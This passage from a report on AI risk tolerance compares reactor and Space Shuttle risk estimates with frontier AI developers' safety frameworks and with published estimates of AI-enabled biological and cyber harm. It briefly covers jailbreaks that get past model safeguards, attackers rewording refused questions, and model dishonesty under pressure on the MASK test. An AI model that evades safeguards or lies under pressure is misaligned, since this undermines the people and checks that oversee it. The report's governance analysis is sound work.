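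This comparison may not be a fair test of the study, which covered American reactors. Only one of the accidents happened in the United States, and Chernobyl was a Soviet design. Three accidents are also too few to estimate a rate precisely. If the true rate were 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of three or more accidents in 15,000 reactor-years would be about 4%. At 1 in 10,000, it would be about 19%, so the record is weak evidence that reactors have missed the benchmark on average.

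Other choices make the record look worse. Benjamin and colleagues count the three Fukushima meltdowns as one accident, but the benchmark applies to each reactor, so one could instead count five core melts in total, or 1 in 3,000 reactor-years. The early accident rate was also higher than the average. The first two accidents occurred within about 4,000 reactor-years, a rate of 1 in 2,000, or ten times the prediction. Benjamin and colleagues conclude that the total risk at the time of the study was 4 to 10 times what the study predicted.

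They attribute the gap mainly to risks the study omitted. At Three Mile Island, poor control room instruments kept operators from understanding what was happening, a cause the study had not included. At Chernobyl, operators took harmful actions of a kind that risk analyses did not yet cover. Only Fukushima came from a known risk, and one accident in 15,000 reactor-years is close to the prediction, though they acknowledge that some people would call Fukushima an underappreciated risk too. This explanation defends the study's estimates of the risks it included, but not its estimate of total risk, which a headroom calculation needs.

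### What NASA believed about the Shuttle

The Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart on 28 January 1986, on the programme's 25th flight, killing all seven people aboard. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident, and wrote an appendix to its report titled *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He found that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. The higher estimates came from working engineers and the very low ones from managers. He noted that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

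There was the same disagreement about the main engines. Managers estimated the chance of failure at 1 in 100,000. Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer, estimated 1 in 10,000, and NASA's own engineers at the Marshall center estimated 1 in 300. An independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable.

The evidence was enough to rule out the lowest risk estimates. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, with 13 of the failures in the first half. Feynman guessed the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one new kind of failure. A mission used each engine for about 500 seconds, so his guess implied a failure risk of about 1 in 500 per engine per mission, before counting problems NASA already knew about. Each Shuttle also used two solid-fuel rockets. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or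 about 1 in 24. Feynman thought great care might bring this rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000.

NASA officials replied that these were rockets without crews, and that on a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. In this report's terms, the officials had confused a risk estimate with a risk tolerance. NASA had no numerical tolerance of its own to compare with an estimate, and it formally defined risk as a "qualitative" chance of loss, according to a later National Academies audit.

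### How safety margins disappeared

NASA officials did claim a margin on the part whose failure destroyed *Challenger*. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the booster rockets, and hot gas had eroded some of them on earlier flights, once to a third of the ring's radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when cut to a depth of a full radius, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had not intended the rings to erode at all. He compared the claim to finding a crack a third of the way through a beam in a new bridge and calling that a safety factor of three. Nobody understood the cause of the erosion well enough to rule out three times as much on the next flight.

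NASA also relaxed its limits. For the turbine blades in the engines' fuel pumps, it originally required two samples to run without failure for twice the time it wanted to certify. American aviation regulators counted a cracked blade as a failure. After cracks appeared in tests, the earliest at 1,375 seconds, NASA allowed blades to run for up to 1,375 seconds, which removed the factor of two. It then defended the system by counting only a completely broken blade as a failure, and by that definition no engine had failed. Feynman thought such changes happened when engineers couldn't meet the original standards in time for the launch schedule.

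He offered two explanations for the managers' figure. They may have wanted to reassure the government and protect their funding, or they may have believed the figure because they communicated so badly with their engineers. According to *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, NASA had stopped analysing risk this way during the Apollo moon programme because the results were disturbingly high and it wanted to avoid public concern. That decision also left the managers with little analysis to contradict their figure.

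### How much of the headroom was error

The Shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011, and NASA lost two vehicles with their crews, *Challenger* and then *Columbia* in 2003. That is about one loss per 68 flights.

Near the end of the Shuttle programme, NASA estimated what the risk had been at earlier stages. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) describes how the study started from the then-current PRA and reversed design changes and other developments to recover the risk at each stage. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) reports that the chance of losing the Shuttle was 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16, ending with *Challenger*'s final flight. Benjamin and colleagues give Hamlin's figure for the first flight as 1 in 12.

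These estimates may be somewhat high. If the risk of loss was 1 in 9 per flight and later 1 in 10, NASA had only about a 7% chance of completing the 24 flights before the *Challenger* disaster without a loss. Alternatively, NASA may have been lucky. Either way, the true risk was clearly far higher than 1 in 100,000.

Suppose NASA had declared a tolerance of 1 in 1,000 per flight. The table shows the headroom it would have reported under each estimate.

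| Basis of the estimate | Chance of loss per flight | Headroom ratio | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers before *Challenger* | 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 2.0 |
| Working engineers before *Challenger* | 1 in 100 | 0.1 | −1.0 |
| NASA's later estimate for flights 10 to 25 | 1 in 10 | 0.01 | −2.0 |
| Record of all 135 flights | 1 in 68 | 0.07 | −1.2 |

The managers estimated the Shuttle's risk at one hundredth of the tolerance. NASA later estimated it at a hundred times the tolerance, so all of the apparent headroom was error. A different tolerance would change both ratios but not the factor of 10,000 between the two estimates.

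A detailed PRA would have avoided most of this error. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the true risk just before the *Challenger* flight was about five times what such a PRA would have found at the time. With a true risk of 1 in 10, the PRA would have given about 1 in 50, which is 2,000 times the managers' figure. The remaining factor of 5 came from dangers that nobody had yet recognised or taken seriously enough.

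NASA adopted PRA after the accident, and its estimates became much more realistic. In 1989 it gave odds of 1 in 80 to 1 in 800, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Building Another Space Shuttle Favored in Congressional Report* (1989). Two decades later, Hamlin, Canga and colleagues calculated 1 in 85, with a 90% range from 1 in 123 to 1 in 59, in *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*. They note that this agrees well with the two losses in 129 flights by then. But they built the model after both accidents, so the agreement doesn't show that the model could have predicted either.

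### Errors in other new systems

Benjamin and colleagues compared the early risk of several systems with the part of that risk that came from known causes. The results show how large a safety margin a new technology may need.

| System | Total early risk divided by known risk |
|---|---|
| Molniya and Soyuz rockets | about 10 |
| Commercial reactors | 4 to 10 |
| Space Shuttle before flight 25 | about 5 |
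| Atlas rocket | about 3 |
| Delta rocket | about 1 |

Molniya and Soyuz, which the Soviet Union developed under extreme time pressure, have the highest ratio among the rockets. Delta has the lowest because its designers started from an existing rocket, Thor, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. Frontier AI developers work quickly and have little experience of catastrophic failures, so they are more like the Soviet rocket builders than Delta's designers.

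The rockets' total risk typically halved after about 40 flights because engineers fixed each hidden fault after it caused a failure. By contrast, Hamlin found that the Shuttle's risk hardly changed over the first 25 flights and fell substantially only after the two accidents had exposed its main causes. NASA also raised the total risk by about 80% when it changed how it applied foam to the fuel tank so that it could stop using Freon. An AI developer can learn from small incidents and near misses, but it can't plan to learn about its worst risks from a catastrophe.

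### Why the reactor figures were more useful

The reactor estimates were also wrong, but by at most a factor of about ten, and the NRC could use them to make decisions. Four features of the reactor system help explain the difference.

The nuclear regulator sets the benchmark, so an operator that wants to make a change can't loosen it. NASA wanted to launch the Shuttle and also decided what counted as a failure. AI developers are in NASA's position because they set their own limits.

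Reactor analysts also have data on component failures, because pumps and valves fail often enough for them to measure the rates, even though core damage is rare. NASA had useful data on its engines and rockets too, but its managers weren't using a method that required them to consider it. An AI developer can measure how often a safeguard fails in tests. It has much less evidence about how often people will attempt an attack and how they will adapt to the safeguard, so scenario models of AI harm depend heavily on expert judgement.

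Outsiders check the risk analysis. NRC staff review each application and reach their own judgement, and the nuclear industry has a peer review programme for PRAs. NASA later had independent experts review its Shuttle methodology. AI has some outside checking, since some developers let other organisations test their models, but testing a model is different from checking an estimate of the total risk.

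Finally, the nuclear industry shares a method. American engineering societies publish a standard for reactor PRAs, which the NRC endorses, and the NRC accepts "consensus" models that have a published basis, peer review and wide adoption. Estimates for different plants are therefore roughly comparable, and a reviewer can tell when an analyst has departed from normal practice. AI has no equivalent. Jackson and colleagues looked for an agreed state of the art in AI risk modelling and did not find one.

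AI lacks an externally set risk limit, good failure data and a shared method for estimating risk, and it has only some outside review. The reactor record suggests that a developer should want a headroom ratio of at least 10 even if its analysis is good. If its analysis is closer in quality to that of NASA's managers, a calculated ratio of 100 could be entirely due to estimation error.

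## SaferAI's proposal for a stated AI risk tolerance

Nuclear regulators start from a declared limit on risk and work back to what a plant needs to stay within it. Campos and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, propose the same approach for AI. A developer would state a risk tolerance, then work out how capable a model can be and how good its safeguards must be to keep the risk below it.

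### From a tolerance to measurable thresholds

The tolerance can limit the probability of a measured loss, such as less than an X% chance per year of $Y million in damage, or of a described scenario. Campos and colleagues give the example of at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The scenario needs careful wording, because "damage" could mean an hour without power or a month without water, and a 10% chance of the second is far more serious.

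Nobody can measure a small annual risk directly, so the developer translates its tolerance into two kinds of measurement. The first kind, key risk indicators, shows how dangerous the situation is. Most are a model's scores on capability tests, but some measure outside conditions, such as cybercriminals' growing use of language models, which can raise the risk even if the model stays the same.

Key control indicators measure how well the safeguards work. For containment, the indicator might be how hard the model is to steal. For deployment, it might be how many conversations a month jailbreak the model, or get past its safeguards. A third type concerns evidence that a model able to cause serious harm won't do so, such as the share of its neural network that researchers can reverse-engineer. Campos and colleagues noted in early 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated a method of this type that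 gave strong guarantees for large language models.

The developer sets thresholds for these indicators in pairs. If a model reaches a certain score, the safeguards must reach a certain standard, and if they can't, development stops until they can. To choose the pairs, the developer needs a risk model, which sets out the steps from an AI model's ability to a harm and gives each step a probability. Campos and colleagues suggest asking experts, for example, which hacking task a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into an S&P 500 company by 10 percentage points. Scores on a test made up of such tasks would then correspond to real-world risk in a known way, unlike scores on most benchmarks.

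SaferAI wants developers to do most of this work before the final training run. Safeguards take time to build, and a developer is under less commercial pressure to cut corners before it has a finished model to sell.

### A worked pair

Campos and colleagues give one fictional pair. If a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking challenges, the developer must reach security level 3, on a scale from the research organisation RAND for how well a company protects a model from theft. This is meant to keep the annual risk of causing $500 million in economic damage below 1%. (The paper says damages "below $500M", presumably a slip for "above".)

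The proposal doesn't show how the three numbers fit together, but a simple risk model can. Suppose the damage can only happen if criminals steal the model and use it for cyber attacks. The annual risk is then the chance of a theft times the chance that the thieves cause $500 million in damage. Suppose also that the developer's current security leaves a 5% chance of theft each year, and that level 3 would cut this to 2%. The table shows the headroom ratio against the 1% tolerance as the model improves. All the probabilities are invented.

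| Cybench score | Chance that thieves cause the damage | Headroom ratio with existing security | Headroom ratio with level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5% | 4 | 10 |
| 60% | 20% | 1 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 50% | 0.4 | 1 |

At a score of 60%, the existing security gives a risk of 5% × 20% = 1%, which uses up the whole tolerance. The developer needs level 3 from that point, which reduces the risk to 0.4%. At 80% it needs something better than level 3. Any two of the tolerance, the capability threshold and the control threshold determine the third. Campos and colleagues observe that developers have few safeguards against the worst risks, so in practice they can vary only the model's capability. If this developer had nothing better than level 3, it would have to stop at 80%.

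A pair of thresholds gives only a pass or a fail. With level 3 in place, a model that scores 61% and one that scores 79% both pass, although headroom is about 2.5 for the first and just over 1 for the second. Reporting the ratio would show that the second model is close to the limit.

The tolerance also has to cover every route to the harm. If criminals could cause the same damage by jailbreaking the public version of the model, with an annual risk of 0.3%, the total risk at a score of 60% would be 0.7% and the ratio would fall from 2.5 to 1.4. Errors in the experts' estimates matter just as much. If the thieves' chance of success was 60% rather than 20%, the risk from theft alone would be 1.2%, and the developer would be over its limit even though it had passed its own test.

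Campos and colleagues acknowledge that current methods can't rigorously show that a given control threshold keeps risk below the tolerance. SaferAI has since built models of cyber risk to help fill this gap.

SaferAI also wants each developer to keep a risk register that lists the person responsible for each risk, the risk before and after safeguards, and the expected remaining risk for each pair of thresholds. To produce a headroom report, a developer with such a register would only have to compare the remaining risk with the tolerance and publish the result.

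### An earlier and more cautious proposal

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, had already recommended in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions. For example, a risk threshold might be that a model must not raise the probability of a given amount of damage from cybercrime by more than a set number of percentage points.

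They gave risk thresholds this limited role because they thought estimates of AI risk were too unreliable. There is little data from past incidents, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which have the intelligence on who might attack and how. A risk threshold should therefore "inform" a decision without determining it. Crossing one might require a company to tell its board or a regulator, or to run more tests. A company could even keep a capability threshold that its own estimates suggested was too lax, if the model's benefits were large or the company had good reason to distrust the estimates.

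Campos and colleagues also use the tolerance mainly to set other thresholds, but they are stricter in requiring a developer to stop if it can't meet those thresholds. A headroom report would go further by comparing the risk estimate directly with the tolerance. Other industries commonly do this. Koessler and colleagues thought AI developers should not yet rely on such comparisons, but expected them to become more useful if risk estimates improved.

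SaferAI also sees advantages in stating a limit on risk. A company that measures cyber and biological risks in the same unit, such as expected deaths, can avoid spending heavily on the smaller risk while neglecting the larger one. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for the company to decide afterward that whatever risk it found is acceptable. But the limit gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. One remedy SaferAI suggests is to ask separate assessors about each stage of a biological attack, from the idea to the release, so that nobody estimates the total.

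### Who should set the limit

Both groups think regulators should set the risk tolerance. The public bears most of the risk from an AI catastrophe, so Campos and colleagues want a democratically legitimate process to decide how much risk is acceptable. They point to aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration, not airlines or manufacturers, set a limit on catastrophic failures equivalent to one in about 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single plane.

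Until regulators act, Campos and colleagues want developers to set their own tolerances, consult the public about them, and justify any significant departure from the norms of other industries. Those norms vary greatly. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable annual probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million, a British limit for transporting dangerous substances, to 1 in 100 billion, a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels. A developer that estimated its risk of such an accident at 1 in 100 million would have a headroom ratio of 100 by the British standard and 0.001 by the Swiss one. A developer could therefore justify a very wide range of tolerances by citing another industry's norms.

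### Dividing the limit among developers

Campos and colleagues define a risk tolerance as the total risk that society will accept from AI systems. They compare it to a budget, which a developer can divide among capabilities. A company that wanted to improve its model's coding, for example, might allocate more of the budget to the risk of cyber attacks. Campos and colleagues don't say how to divide society's budget among developers.

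Suppose a regulator decides that the public should face at most a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of an AI catastrophe, and six developers each adopt that figure as their own tolerance. If each runs a risk at that limit, the public faces a total risk of about 6 in 10,000. To keep the total at 1 in 10,000, each developer could have a tolerance of only 1 in 60,000. A developer with an estimated risk of 1 in 50,000 would then have a headroom ratio of 0.83 instead of 5 and would exceed its tolerance.

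Equal shares are the simplest rule, but their size depends on the number of developers. If a seventh company entered the market, each share would shrink to 1 in 70,000, and a company could end up over its limit without changing anything. Shares based on revenue or usage would favour the largest companies. A regulator could also let developers trade their shares, as some governments do with pollution permits. But risk is harder to measure than emissions, so a developer that underestimated its risk could sell headroom it didn't have.

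Aviation and nuclear regulators avoid this problem by limiting the risk per flight hour or per reactor-year. They don't have to divide a total limit among companies, and a new airline doesn't change the others' limits, but the total risk grows with the amount of flying. AI has no obvious equivalent of a flight hour. A limit per model would let a developer increase its total risk by releasing more models, and a limit per query would make little sense for a model that thieves could copy and run themselves.

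According to Koessler and colleagues, the American rocket launch industry used to have separate risk limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. It replaced them with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three combined, which is roughly their sum. This simplified licensing and let a launch with very little toxic risk carry slightly more risk from debris. An AI developer with one tolerance for all catastrophes would have the same flexibility.

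### How developers measure up

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which SaferAI first published in December 2025, scored twelve developers' safety frameworks on 65 criteria taken from the proposal by Campos and colleagues. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A developer that copied the best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. Its lowest score on the assessment's four parts would have been 39%, for risk analysis and evaluation, which includes the tolerance.

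Meta scored highest on setting a risk tolerance, with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. The table lists the highest score on some of the criteria.

| What the framework should contain | Highest score |
|---|---|
| A tolerance described at least in words | 75% (Meta) |
| A tolerance that combines probability and severity | 10% (Meta, OpenAI and Magic) |
| Outside guidance on where to set the tolerance | 10% (Google DeepMind) |
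| Numerical limits for safeguards against misuse | 10% or less |
| Reasons to think the paired thresholds keep risk below the tolerance | 50% (Google DeepMind) |

Most developers could describe what they wanted to prevent. Meta listed specific outcomes, such as widespread economic damage from fraud and scams. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. But neither company stated what probability of such harm it would accept.

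SaferAI judged developers against its own proposal, and it had helped one of them, G42, write its framework. SaferAI calls the criteria aspirational. It published its reasons for every score, so readers can check them. It assessed only published frameworks, so it may have missed internal limits that developers don't disclose.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is a partial update. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, used SaferAI's indicators for safety frameworks but had a panel of seven experts give letter grades, so its results aren't directly comparable with SaferAI's. Anthropic's framework got the highest grade, a B−. The index found that thresholds were still rarely quantitative. Anthropic had by then published a second framework, which defines large-scale harm as including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion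 in damage from a single incident. Under this framework, whether a risk is acceptable depends on the scale and probability of the harm, but the index reports no figure for the probability. Google DeepMind distinguished severe harm from significant harm without defining either in detail.

### xAI's numerical limits

xAI came closest to publishing limits that an outsider could check. In a draft from February 2025, xAI (2025) included placeholders such as "X% (e.g. 15%)" for a virology test on which expert virologists average 22.1%, and promised to set the thresholds later. Its August framework instead contained two limits on a model's behaviour, and xAI (2025) kept both in the December version:

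- A model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal test about biology and chemistry.
- A model must be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a public test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

The first limit looks like a numerical threshold for a safeguard, so SaferAI's score of 10% or less for every developer on that criterion seems harsh.

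A developer can calculate headroom against limits like these. If a model answered 1 in 100 restricted questions, its ratio would be 5. But converting this headroom on a test score into headroom on the risk of a catastrophe would require a risk model. An attacker can also reword a question and ask again. If each attempt had an independent 1 in 20 chance of getting an answer, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed 64% of the time.

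The first limit is also not paired with a measure of the model's knowledge. It stays at 1 in 20 even though an answer from an expert-level model could be far more dangerous than one from a model that makes basic mistakes. Under Campos and colleagues' proposal, the developer would tighten the limit as the model improved. The Future of Life Institute similarly criticised xAI for not connecting its limits to specific threats or safeguards.

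The limit on dishonesty has an even weaker connection to catastrophe. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog, argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with the kind of misalignment that could cause one. xAI dismissed concerns about the MASK results of Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model, by saying that few people would use it as a general assistant. The post criticises xAI for this, and the framework made no exception for coding models.

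Neither limit appears to apply any longer, because xAI (2026) left both out of the framework that took effect on 30 June. That framework borrows much of its structure from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. xAI now estimates the probability and severity of each risk, compares the result with acceptance criteria, and includes a safety margin. These are the parts of a headroom calculation, and they concern actual harm rather than test scores. But xAI gives no values for the criteria or the margin, so outsiders can check less than they could under the old limits.

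### Whether developers should state a number

The Frontier Model Forum objects that risk thresholds are hard to apply reliably. Two competent teams could examine the same model, produce risk estimates that differ by a factor of a hundred, and disagree about whether it was over the limit. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends thresholds specific enough that different evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict. A limit on the probability of a million deaths is much closer to what the public cares about than a limit on MASK scores, but only the latter can currently meet that standard.

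MIRI argues that developers should quantify their beliefs so that others can criticise them. The *Challenger* investigation supports this. Feynman could show that a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing a Shuttle was absurd because NASA's managers had given that number. If they had only called the risk low, he would have had much less to test. Similarly, a critic of the worked pair could dispute the 20% chance that thieves succeed and calculate the effect of a higher figure.

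A developer could reconcile the two positions by publishing its risk tolerance, its risk estimate and its reasoning, while still using capability and control thresholds to decide on releases. This is close to what Koessler and colleagues recommend. The main danger is that a precise figure looks more trustworthy than it is. They warn that a company could exploit the uncertainty to get the estimate it wants, with "an added veneer of plausibility".

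The Forum also worries that a fixed threshold could put a developer at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. This objection applies more strongly to a voluntary limit than to one that a regulator imposes on every developer.

Developers also have a legal reason to stay vague about how much risk they will tolerate. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million if the developer violates its own published framework, and the state could enforce a promise to keep risk below 1 in 10,000 a year much more easily than a promise to keep risk "acceptable".

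## Published estimates of AI-enabled biological and cyber harm

Researchers have estimated how much AI could add to the risk of biological and cyber attacks. Some asked experts to forecast the probability of a disaster directly. Others divided the disaster into steps, estimated each step and multiplied the results, much as reactor analysts do. A developer could use either method to produce the risk estimate needed to calculate headroom, but the published biological estimates are very uncertain, with the top of each range about 30 to 200 times the bottom.

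### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate predictions. Respondents estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%.

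The respondents then forecast the risk again, assuming each of 13 results that AI models might achieve in early 2026. If a model matched the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting experiments, the median expert put the risk at 1.5%. Several other capabilities had effects of similar size, and the superforecasters' medians were close to the experts'.

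The 0.3% includes epidemics in which AI plays no part, so the relevant figure for headroom is the increase of about 1.2 percentage points. This increase is about 120 times the tolerance of 1 in 10,000 a year used in the earlier examples, but it covers all developers combined.

Most respondents thought no model would match the virologists until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched them by April 2025. A developer that relied on these forecasts would have had to raise its estimate immediately rather than gradually over five years.

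The median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. On these estimates, the two measures together would remove about nine-tenths of the risk added by AI. But a developer controls only the first, so it shouldn't count the full reduction until governments have passed the screening law.

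These medians are hard to reconcile. Experts saw slightly more danger in a model that matched virologists on a test than in one that had enabled half of non-experts to make a virus. They may have taken the test result as a sign of wider abilities, or may not have compared their answers to the two questions.

### A laboratory trial of the same risk

Active Site, a nonprofit, later ran an experiment that forecasters could check their views against. It gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks related to making a virus, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and several AI models from mid-2025. In the internet-only group, 6.6% completed all three core tasks, compared with 5.2% in the AI group. The difference was not statistically significant.

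Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report what 77 people had predicted beforehand.

| Group | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the work but made the worst predictions. Parry and colleagues caution that the groups were small, with only 17 virologists, and that this was a single trial. Still, a developer that asks only subject experts to estimate risk could get a worse estimate than one that also asks skilled forecasters.

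The respondents disagreed much more about the risk of an outbreak than about the trial. They forecast the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, but a quarter of respondents said 0.005% or less and another quarter said 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high.

Sixty-five people answered again after learning the results. Of these, 26 lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the range became much narrower. The respondents had also seen one another's forecasts by then, so some may have moved towards the group for that reason alone.

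The trial is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem, because the percentages correspond to about five successes in one group and four in the other. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval for AI's effect runs from cutting the success rate by almost 80% to nearly tripling it. The models are also more than a year old. Asked to suppose that a repeat of the trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without, respondents gave a median forecast of 0.7% for an outbreak.

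By contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), by Scale Labs and its partners, found that novices with AI beat trained experts on several computer-based biology benchmarks. A developer's estimate therefore depends heavily on which evidence it uses. The annual risk would be about 1.5% based on the virology test and about 0.2% based on the laboratory trial, although the two surveys had different respondents and slightly different definitions of harm. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a sceptical review, found that studies in this area were often speculative or limited in their methods.

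### A model of a lone attacker

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, built up an estimate for one kind of attack, in which a single person or a very small group starts an epidemic. His model has six parameters:

- the number of people with a given level of training;
- the share of them who could make a virus;
- the share whom the authorities would catch or stop;
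- the share who would try in a given year;
- the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic;
- the number of deaths if it does.

He estimated these from past cases, comparisons with other fields, a forecasting survey and interviews. He then changed some of them to represent a more capable AI system that enabled an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helped people plan an attack. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the report and made their own estimates. The table gives the annual probability of an epidemic from such an attack, with 90% intervals in brackets.

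| Estimate | Without the AI capability | With it, before safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| His reviewers (medians) | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |

The reviewers' figures are close to his, but reading his report first may have influenced them. Despite this agreement, the top of his range with AI is more than 80 times the bottom.

A capability test can inform only some of these parameters. Righetti assumed that AI would double the share of people without specialist training who try in a given year. If that assumption is wrong, more testing of the model won't correct it.

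### From attackers to damage

Cyber attacks are much more common than biological ones, so researchers have more data for each step. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models for SaferAI, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each estimates expected annual damage as

number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success.

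Murray and colleagues estimated an attack's chance of success stage by stage. They took the stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a public framework that sorts attackers' actions into 14 categories, and kept only the categories in which failure would end the attack.

Small changes to several factors can add up to a large one. The figures below are invented.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 |
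| Attempts per group per year | 50 | 60 |
| Chance of success | 10% | 15% |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $220,000 |
| Expected annual damage | $100 million | $238 million |

No factor rises by more than half, but the expected damage more than doubles. A developer that tested only whether its model made attacks more likely to succeed would miss much of the increase.

### From benchmark scores to probabilities

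Murray and colleagues first estimated what each factor would be without AI, mostly from public data that predated criminals' widespread use of AI. They then linked the factors to two benchmarks: Cybench, the set of hacking challenges in SaferAI's fictional pair of thresholds, and BountyBench, which contains 40 real software vulnerabilities. They ranked each benchmark's tasks by difficulty and measured a model's ability by the hardest task it could solve.

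Experts linked scores to risk by estimating, for each of five tasks, what a factor's value would be if attackers had an AI model that could solve that task and all the easier ones. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They repeated their estimates after a group discussion. SaferAI had earlier tried this on a single step of one cyber scenario, in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025).

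Collecting estimates from experts is slow. One scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, required 50 sets of estimates from each expert. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. SaferAI's *Quantitative AI risk assessment* reports that the scenario took eight weeks and cost $10,000. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues instead simulated experts by giving the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 five professional personas. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

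A Bayesian network for each scenario combines the estimates. In this type of diagram, each factor has a probability distribution that depends on the factors leading into it. The benchmark scores come first, so changing a score changes the distributions of all the factors that depend on it.

They then ran a Monte Carlo simulation. Each run picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from the range that expert gave, and multiplies the values to estimate annual damage. Many runs produce a distribution that reflects both each expert's uncertainty and the disagreement among experts. Using one expert per run matters because someone who expects many attackers may also expect them to succeed often. Mixing experts' answers within a run would lose that correlation and make extreme results look too rare.

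### What the cyber models found

The best AI models of late 2025 increased expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in phishing by amateurs. Estimated damage was even higher, and more uncertain, for a hypothetical model that could solve every task in both benchmarks.

Expected damage fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that existing AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. Murray and colleagues also found that the simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the estimates without AI, which lowered the average by removing some of the very high values. Part of the apparent fall in risk may therefore come from overconfidence.

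Both human and simulated experts estimated the ransomware scenario for small businesses. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These differences compounded, and the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times as large. A developer could therefore gain an order of magnitude of headroom just by replacing its human experts with simulated ones.

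The human estimates were also very skewed. A minority of very high values raised the mean above the middle half of the simulated results. The experts differed in how well they judged their own uncertainty. Some gave wide ranges when their estimates were far from the group's, but others were almost as confident when they disagreed with everyone as when they agreed.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They think the models are more useful for comparisons, such as identifying which stages of an attack AI helps with most.

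These results are also hard to use for headroom because the models estimate average annual damage, not the probability of a harm of a given size. An average of $10 million a year could come from 1,000 attacks that cost $10,000 each or from a 1 in 100 chance each year of a single $1 billion attack. Only the second would count against a tolerance for catastrophes. The simulation's distribution doesn't give the probability of such an attack either, because it describes uncertainty about the average. A 10% chance that the average exceeds $1 billion is different from a 10% chance of a $1 billion attack. Murray and colleagues suggest modelling extreme damage separately.

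### Estimates from 2026

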